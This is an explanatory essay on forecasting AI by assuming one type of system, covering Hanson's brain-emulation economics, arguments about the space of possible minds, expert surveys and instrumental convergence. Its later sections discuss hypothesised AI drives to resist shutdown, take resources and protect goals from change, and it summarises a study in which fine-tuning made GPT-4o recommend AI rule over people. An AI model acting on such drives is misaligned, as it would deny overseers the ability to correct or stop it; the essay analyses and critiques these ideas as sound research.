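# Forecasting AI by studying one type of system in detail

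## The problem and the terms it needs

Engineers could build AI in many ways, and its effects on work, wealth and safety depend partly on which one they use. One way to forecast these effects is to assume a particular kind of system, such as a computer copy of a human brain or an agent built on a language model, and work out in detail what a world containing it would be like. Such a forecast does not cover AI in general, but the forecaster can draw on what people already know about that kind of system and the markets and institutions around it.

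Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, has taken this approach further than almost anyone. In a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and a 2016 book, he described a world in which copied human brains are the first AI to match people at most jobs. He opened the essay by observing that so much else may change before space colonies or nanotechnology arrive that our view of their effects fades "into a fog of possibilities". He thought copied brains were an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", because their arrival would have sharp consequences whatever had happened before.

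The image applies to what would follow once copied brains existed. Hanson separately guessed that they would come before other human-level AI. His main argument was that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt.

Two decades later, AI researchers still had no shared answer to that question. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them tick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%. Brain emulation got 29.0%, and 32.5% ticked methods that were "currently completely unknown". Logic-based systems got 21.3%, according to the full results that the conference series PT-AI put online. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded, and their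 answers differed by community. Nobody in the group of highly cited AI authors chose brain emulation, while 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, did. A reader of Hanson's book in 2016 therefore had good reason to be unsure what kind of AI to think about.

### What would an AI worker cost?

A forecast about AI depends on which kind of AI it covers. For example, if AI can do most jobs, the kind of AI affects what it will earn, or what its users will pay for it.

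A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson described how one would be made in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. A neuroscientist would scan one brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. Researchers would model mathematically how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of internal state, then combine the scan and the cell models into a model of the whole brain. None of this requires anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Speaking to John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and write a new one that does the same things, or can write an emulator that lets the old program run on the new computer.

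Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches a person's outward behaviour is therefore not an em. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an em would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

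An em would have a person's skills and most of a person's wants, so it could accept a wage or refuse one. But it would also be software, and copies of a willing em could fill every opening in its trade. Hanson's formula in the io9 interview has three terms:

**em wage ≈ hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium**

The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. To illustrate the middle term with invented figures, suppose it costs $200,000 to train a good em lawyer. A single copy would have to earn back the whole sum, but if there are a million copies, each has to earn back only 20 cents, and the wage settles a little above the rent of the computer. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) puts almost all em wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

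A hand-written program would have quite different economics. Programmers write its instructions from their own understanding of the task, which is what Hanson meant by "A.I." in 1994. They would also choose its goals, so nobody would need to pay it. Its owner would price it like other software, to recover the cost of writing it. Its running cost is much harder to estimate than an em's. An em has to do something like the brain's own computation, for which Hanson assumed 10^15 instructions per second as an illustration, but a well-designed program might need far less. He thought the hardware of 1994 might already be good enough to run a slow artificial contract lawyer.

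The income would also go to different people. Hanson likened having loyal human-level programs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner little reason to work. In his em scenario, the share of world income that goes to wages rises. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because people could own ems too, and supply and demand determine the price of labour, not who receives it. Hanson replies that slavery yields little profit when wages are already near subsistence.

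The third case is a trained neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers run the network on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. A large language model is a neural network trained mostly on text. Its units are only loosely inspired by biological neurons, and it does not copy any particular person's brain.

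A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. The tools may include a web browser, a memory store or control of a computer. Developers connect them to the model with software called scaffolding, which lets the system plan, act, observe the result and plan again.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each task the agent then performs uses computing power, and the amount depends on how many intermediate steps the model generates before it answers. Rivals can sometimes avoid much of the development cost by training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning one such model, not counting the cost of pre-training.

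Analysts disagree about how costs are changing even for agents that people can buy today. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, to study how performance rises with spending. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is growing exponentially. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It looked at tasks of the length where a model succeeds half the time, and found that the ratio of the model's cost to the cost of paying a human for the same task had not increased across successive frontier models. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length, which still doubled about every three months. Hanson could at least derive a rough answer for ems from theory, but the answer for language-model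 agents depends on measurements that nobody could have made in 1994 or 2016.

The type of AI system also affects which human jobs are at risk. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson argued that ems would be such close substitutes for people that if they were much better at any one job, they would probably be better at nearly all of them. Machines very unlike humans could leave many jobs that people still do better. As of early 2026, trained networks looked more like these machines than like ems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their abilities as "jagged", meaning strong on some difficult tasks and weak on others that seem simpler.

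### Scenarios and conditional forecasts

The *design space* is the set of all AI systems that anyone could in principle build. A *type of AI* is a class of these systems that are made in the same way, such as ems or language-model agents. A *scenario* is a connected description of a possible future, derived from stated assumptions. Its *defining assumptions* are the few premises that distinguish it from other scenarios.

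Hanson's scenario of a world of ems (emulated human brains) has roughly three defining assumptions, and if any of them fails, it becomes a different scenario. The first is that ems are cheap, and their owners can copy them and run them at different speeds. The second is that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. The third is that when ems arrive, other AI is less than halfway to human ability. Hanson supported the third with an informal poll of veteran AI researchers, whose typical estimate was that their subfield had covered five to ten percent of the distance in twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson also assumes competitive markets and light regulation, partly because simple cases are easier to analyse, but someone could change these assumptions and still be studying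 a world of ems. AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, starts from language-model agents instead.

A scenario in this sense need not be a future its author wants. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson says he first looks for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, and leaves hopes and fears for later.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability attached. A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held, and it leaves open how likely they are. "If the dam breaks, the village will flood" can be an excellent conditional forecast even if the dam never breaks. "If ems come first, wages will fall to near the cost of hardware" has the same form. Its weakness is that nobody can check it directly unless ems do come first.

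Institutions use both forecasts and scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes capability forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, as well as four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to accelerating progress by 2030.

### Splitting a forecast by type

Elementary probability links the conditional forecast to the unconditional one:

**P(outcome) = P(type) × P(outcome given type) + P(other types) × P(outcome given other types)**

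Let "type" mean that ems are the first AI cheap and capable enough to replace people in most jobs. "Other types" must cover every alternative, including the case where no such AI ever appears, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. Let the outcome be that by 2100 most people can no longer earn a living by working.

As an invented example, a reader in 2016 might think ems have a 30% chance of coming first, and that the outcome is 80% likely if they do and 40% likely otherwise. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. A scenario study like Hanson's book helps estimate only the 0.8, and the reader has to get the other numbers elsewhere.

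How much the factor matters depends on its weight, the probability that ems come first. If the book persuades the reader to raise the factor from 0.8 to 0.9, the forecast rises from 52% to 55%. A second reader, who gives ems only a 2% chance of coming first but otherwise agrees with the first reader, starts at about 41%, and the same change adds 0.2 percentage points.

Hanson accepts this division of labour. He told Horgan that if we don't know which disruptive technologies will appear when, we can define many scenarios and apply theory to each. He also said that betting markets should estimate how likely each technology is. Müller and Bostrom's percentages don't give those likelihoods, because respondents could tick several approaches and were asked which would contribute to human-level AI rather than which would achieve it first.

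More recent expert opinion has moved much closer to the second reader's view. Respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, noted that machine learning systems already exist. They judged that ems will not arrive soon and that, if they ever do, it will probably be in the distant future or after AGI. But progress on one type is an unreliable guide to progress on another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that emulation has its own technical bottlenecks, so a stall in deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) need not delay ems to the same extent.

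Even a reader who accepts every step of Hanson's reasoning about ems could find that most of the forecast now depends on the second half of the formula. That leaves three questions about the method. Why is it so hard to say anything definite about AI without choosing a type? What does a forecaster gain by choosing a type that may never exist? How can a reader tell whether a long, detailed scenario is useful or merely vivid?

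## Why the variety of possible AI designs limits prediction

Definite claims about AI are hard to make without specifying a type, because the term covers systems that may have very little in common. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the problem its usual name in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan takes Sloman's phrase to include minds that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and AI built in any way we might build it.

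Sloman was more interested in mapping the space of possible minds than in forecasting. Yampolskiy (2014) reports in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman proposed two kinds of work: surveying what different minds can do, and studying how their underlying software explains those abilities. Sloman also thought the space had many discontinuities. If he was right, a forecaster can't safely predict how an AI system will behave by placing it between two systems whose behavior is known.

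In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, warned that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a natural group. Humans form one because we share the same brain architecture, but he thought "AI" was more like a word for everything that isn't a duck. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot, and an AI could be almost anywhere else. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes that the answer to most questions about AI may be that it depends on the exact design.

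### The counting argument

Yudkowsky supported the warning by counting only the designs that someone could specify in a trillion bits, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. He argued that a *universal claim*, meaning a claim meant to hold for all or nearly all AI designs, has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false when applied to all of these designs, and that the claim that at least one of them does some particular thing has as many chances to be true.

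The number of trillion-bit strings is a poor measure of the variety of possible minds. Most of these strings probably don't specify a mind at all, and many of those that do differ in ways nobody would care about. Yampolskiy shows how easily one can multiply minds. Repeatedly copying a mind that has a favourite number, and adding one to the number each time, produces an infinite series of distinct minds. Adding a longer and longer delay after each step of computation produces another. Present-day AI systems can differ in equally trivial ways. A neural network with 62.5 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, fills exactly a trillion bits. Flipping the last bit of one weight would produce a new design by this count, but users would almost certainly never notice.

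The argument also works only if the designs vary in the respect the claim is about. If each design had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of violating a claim, then with this many designs, at least one would almost certainly violate it. But the chances may not be independent, and some claims can't be violated by any design. For example, any program that sorts a long list of *n* items by comparing pairs needs roughly *n* log₂ *n* comparisons in the worst case. The proof doesn't depend on how the program works, so no design in the space can do substantially better.

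The number of possible AI designs can't by itself refute a claim about all of them, but anyone who makes such a claim should be able to explain why differences in design don't matter. Yudkowsky suspected that people usually skip this step and instead imagine themselves in the AI's position, ask what they would do, and take the answer to be a fact about minds in general.

### Why a count gives no probabilities

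A forecaster has a different problem from someone defending a universal claim. A design that nobody ever builds can falsify a claim about all possible AIs, but it has no effect on wages or safety. What matters is how likely people are to build each design:

**P(first system has property X) = the sum, over all designs with property X, of P(people build that design first)**

This formula does not depend on how many designs have the property. As an invented example, suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 possible designs would resist shutdown, but developers' methods have a 95% chance of producing one that wouldn't. The probability that the first system resists shutdown is then 5%. With different methods, it could be 99% for the same set of possible designs. Similarly, nearly every string of a million letters is gibberish, but hardly any published novels are, because novelists don't pick letters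 at random.

The pseudonymous writer segyges makes a similar objection in *counting arguments and ai*, using evolution as an example. Counting all the possible proteins or body parts is misleading if we treat each one as unrelated to the rest, because evolution reuses and modifies what it already has. Hands and feet have basically the same bones in a slightly different arrangement, and the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% similar. A species can also only evolve towards greater fitness where fitness changes smoothly from one design to the next, so an abrupt change in fitness may keep it from reaching a better design that is similar to its own.

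Developers of neural networks face comparable limits. Their algorithms adjust the weights in small steps that reduce error, so developers can only reach designs that a series of such steps leads to, and they often start from an earlier model. They also have to pay for training and find customers for the result. Evidence about how developers search is therefore far more useful for prediction than the size of the space of possible designs, although these limits don't show that the reachable designs are safe or humanlike.

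Focusing on one type of AI still leaves an enormous number of possible systems, since a single network with 62.5 billion weights has 2 to the power of a trillion possible settings. The focus helps a forecaster only because systems made in the same way tend to resemble each other, and how much they do is an empirical question.

### How far practice has narrowed the field

In 2014, Yampolskiy surveyed the minds that engineers had tried to build. These are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, yet he found great variety among them. His categories included neuron-level brain emulators, architectures inspired by biology, systems that manipulate symbols, and "emergent" and "dynamical" systems. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were similarly divided over which approach would work.

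The leading systems of the mid-2020s are much more alike. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly took top places on capability tests before the next overtook it. The four companies worked largely in secret from one another, yet all had invested mostly in the same type of AI, large language models, and got similar results. A forecaster in 2026 who assumes that the next leading system will also be a large trained network is making a much safer bet than anyone could have made in 2014.

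It is less clear that the type will stay fixed until AI can do most human work. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The poll was small, and developers might still train large neural networks after a breakthrough, just in a new way. But researchers don't seem to agree on whether current methods are enough.

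Some of the respondents expect the breakthrough soon. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views, since the two groups add up to 118%. For them, a short timeline doesn't imply that we already know what kind of system will reach AGI.

### Do models of one type resemble each other inside?

Networks with similar test scores could still work very differently inside. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared way of representing the world as they become more capable. Networks turn each input into a list of numbers. The researchers gave pictures to one network and the matching captions to another, then checked whether items with similar lists in the first network also had similar lists in the second. Agreement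 rose as the language models got better, but it was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. The researchers left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator that converts the lists of numbers one model uses to represent text into another model's, without using matched pairs. This would be very hard if the two models arranged their representations in unrelated ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, whether or not their representations are related. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though the networks still tended to place the same items near each other.

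Language models also resemble each other in their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An employer who uses one model to check another's work is therefore getting a less independent check than it seems.

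A small change to a system can greatly change what it tries to do, which none of these studies measures. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile to humans, such as recommending that AI rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. The insecure code alone was not responsible, because the effect disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class.

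The two versions of GPT-4o had the same architecture and nearly all of the same training. Anyone forecasting what systems of this type can do has some reason to generalise from one to another. Forecasts about their aims are more fragile, because they can depend on a few thousand examples that outsiders may never see. (Instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with very different aims would still pursue some of the same means, is an attempt to get around this.)

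### What vague targets do to forecasts

The difficulty discussed so far is that forecasters don't know which system they are talking about. Often they also haven't decided what it must be able to do.

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced any date range to a single estimate. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

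This finding describes the forecasts of that period and doesn't show that a date 15 to 25 years ahead must be wrong. It also comes from published predictions, and people who choose to publish predictions may be unusually confident. The answers were more cautious in one early poll. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) recount in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that Donald Michie questioned the audience of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and that most expected something like human-level AI to take 50 years or more.

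Forecasters have done better when they had something to measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) gives the example of chess. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. "Machine intelligence" has no comparable scale, and the paper suggests that this may be why most other forecasts did poorly.

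### How the wording moves expert surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has run the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and a 50% chance that by 2116 every occupation will be fully automatable ("full automation of labour").

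An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation should be automatable too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

The gap has appeared in every round:

| When researchers answered | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that all occupations are fully automatable | Gap |
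|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The researchers think the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. They also say they don't fully understand the gap between the two dates, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute.

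In the second question, the researchers asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which depends on what machines could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead treats the question as one about adoption, and says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or "every task" may have made them think of things that computers do, while "every occupation" made them think of nurses and plumbers. In either case, their answers depended heavily on what the wording suggested to them.

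The wording of the question affects the answer even when the target stays the same. In 2016 the researchers asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Across such surveys, framing can move the result by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that many people cite as evidence that experts had changed their minds. The direction of the trend is much better evidence than any single date, and the shift may still be real, since the researchers used comparable questions in both years and the date moved in the same direction again in 2024.

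One of the surveys varied both the type of AI and the share of tasks it could do, so the effects of the two can be compared. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences, asking when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. For a collection of separate systems, the median answers were 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. For a single broadly capable system, they were 32.5 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Changing the type moved the median by 7.5 years at most, while going from 90% to 99% of tasks with separate systems added 25 years. This doesn't show that type matters little, because "separate or single" is a much cruder distinction than "em or language-model agent". But forecasters who specify the type of AI carefully could easily lose more accuracy than they gain if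 they are careless about the share of tasks.

The wording of a survey question can also mislead people who read the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched events. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can differ. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody expected the panel as a whole to favour it.

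Better definitions won't remove all of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, describes a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) debated for months without their estimates of AI risk converging. The group also quotes the AI Impacts researchers' warning that their respondents are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

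### Unknown type, date and social response

If we knew for certain that the first AI able to do most jobs would be a language-model agent, we would know what sort of evidence to look at, but not when the agent would arrive or what people would do about it.

The date is uncertain even for a narrow, measurable target. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecaster and expert medians are only two years apart, a much smaller gap than 56 years. But a forecast about a set of software tasks is much narrower than one about most jobs.

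Social response adds more unknowns, because companies have to decide whether to buy the system and reorganise around it, and governments may restrict it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts capability and adoption separately. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. For comparison, it says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them.

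If the two estimates were independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and a gap of under three years would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. They may well be related, since a very capable AI could help companies to adopt it. But anyone who only heard "a 25% chance of AGI by 2027" could easily overestimate the chance of mass automation by 2030. This uncertainty remains even though the author is reasoning mainly from the progress of one type of AI.

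Kilian and colleagues list far more unknowns in a study described by Convergence Analysis. They identified 14 features of the future that matter for AI risk, including the technical approach, the speed of the transition, the leading region and the state of international governance. These features can take 47 values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. If the technical approach had three possible values, fixing it would still leave about five million scenarios.

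This count has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's. Most of the combinations may be very unlikely, and some features depend on each other. Kilian and colleagues dealt with this by asking experts to estimate how likely the different values were, then using a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of their answers. That makes the problem manageable, but the scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

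## Claims meant to hold for every kind of AI

A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of AI people will build can look for conclusions that hold for any design. The limit on sorting programs is one, but it doesn't help forecast wages or safety. Several researchers have argued for more useful ones.

### Instrumental convergence

People who want to climb mountains, write novels or cure malaria can all use money, so a stranger will probably accept a free $1,000, whatever they care about. The instrumental convergence thesis is the same reasoning applied to AI agents with very different final goals.

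Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers would help it play, so it will try to take them. A future version with a different goal would play less chess, so the robot will protect its current goal.

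Omohundro said his claims applied to AI systems whether engineers built them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. However, he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, which leaves out a lot of useful software. A program that translates whatever text it receives, without considering what happens afterwards, could do so extremely well and have no reason to stay switched on.

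He also argued that systems able to modify themselves would come to fit the definition better. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. An agent that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove preferences like these. By a theorem in economics, an agent with no such weaknesses acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. But the reason may be weak. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes this point about inconsistent probabilities, which do little harm to an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker.

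The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard form. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because reaching them would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

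He also explained when these arguments would fail. The argument for survival applies to goals that extend into the future, and software that can make exact copies of itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming smarter. Acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do so efficiently, or whose rivals got there first. To know whether the thesis applies, a forecaster therefore needs to know something about how the AI works and who else has one.

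Bostrom saw convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will aim at. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If it is a close copy of a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Both methods require knowing how people made the agent. Convergence still works when we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, but it gives much vaguer predictions. Nobody can use it to predict a date or how far the agent would go. The thesis is consistent with both a slight preference for staying switched on and a willingness to kill to stay on.

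Even something that would be useful to almost everyone may not be worth pursuing. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

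One reply is that a superintelligence could get technology and resources at a much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims its costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This answer is less convincing for time and energy, since an agent that uses less of them on one task has more left for almost any other.

Philosophers also disagree about whether agents would protect their goals. Gallow considers goal protection the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. They may be right, but that matters less for predicting what agents will do. An agent that ranks its options by how well they serve its current goal will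 usually give a low rank to letting someone change that goal, even if allowing the change wouldn't be irrational.

### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem that supports part of the thesis. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses one of a finite number of actions, and its choice determines how likely each state is to come next. A reward function assigns every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

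Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can stay forever in room A or room B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the journey doesn't matter. We can give the three places rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
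| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is optimal for four of the six reward functions. With 99 rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in 1% of the possible reward orderings.

This generalises because swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A turns any reward function for which shutdown is best into one for which going right is best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and room B adds others that favour right. The theorem requires this kind of symmetry, roughly that the long-run possibilities on one side include a copy of those on the other. "Most" means that for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of ordering them favour the side with more possibilities as favour the other.

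The researchers define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could earn from there, across many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can pick the better of two rooms has a power of 2/3.

Dying in Pac-Man is like going left at the fork. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score. But by the same counting, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than any single place, such as room A. A robot probably won't idle forever in one exact spot, but it might pass through. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave, so an agent that does better elsewhere has to avoid it altogether.

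One can accept the proof and still doubt that it applies to real AI. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the power-seeking result to policies that fall short of optimal by a limited amount. It is still hard to tell whether a trained network comes that close to optimal, or for which reward function, because a network trained with a reward function doesn't necessarily act to maximise it.

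The time it takes to reach the better options matters too. Suppose the rooms are at the end of a corridor, so the agent reaches them ten steps later than it would reach shutdown and earns nothing on the way. Suppose also that it is impatient, and values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. A room's reward then has to be about 2.9 times that of shutdown to make up for the delay, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, going right is now optimal for only two of the six orders. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the delay breaks the symmetry it requires for impatient agents. But many real ways of gaining power take time. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

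A more basic problem is that counting orders treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but that claim is about how developers work and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we should treat an AI's desires as random, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom suggests. He represents desires as a score for each possible outcome. He assumes that we don't expect any outcome to score better than another, and that we can't learn anything about one score from the others. Under these assumptions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. When it has more than two options or makes a series of decisions, he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards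 acts that allow more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping its current desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

The equal odds for any two acts are less of a problem for instrumental convergence than they seem. In one of Gallow's own examples, an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes, any two are equally likely to be the better one, but the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day because four of the five prizes come later. Similarly, almost all of the best plans could begin with acquiring resources even if no plan was more likely than another to be the best.

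Gallow and Turner agree that agents with random goals tend to keep their options open, but Gallow argues that this isn't the same as favouring survival. He imagines an agent that can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so the bias towards keeping its options open would lead it to risk its life.

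He also proves that when an AI with random desires chooses between three acts, each act has at least a 25% chance of being the one it favours. This makes it hard to argue that disaster is the default outcome, but it isn't very reassuring, because if one of the three acts were disastrous, the AI would have at least a 25% chance of choosing it.

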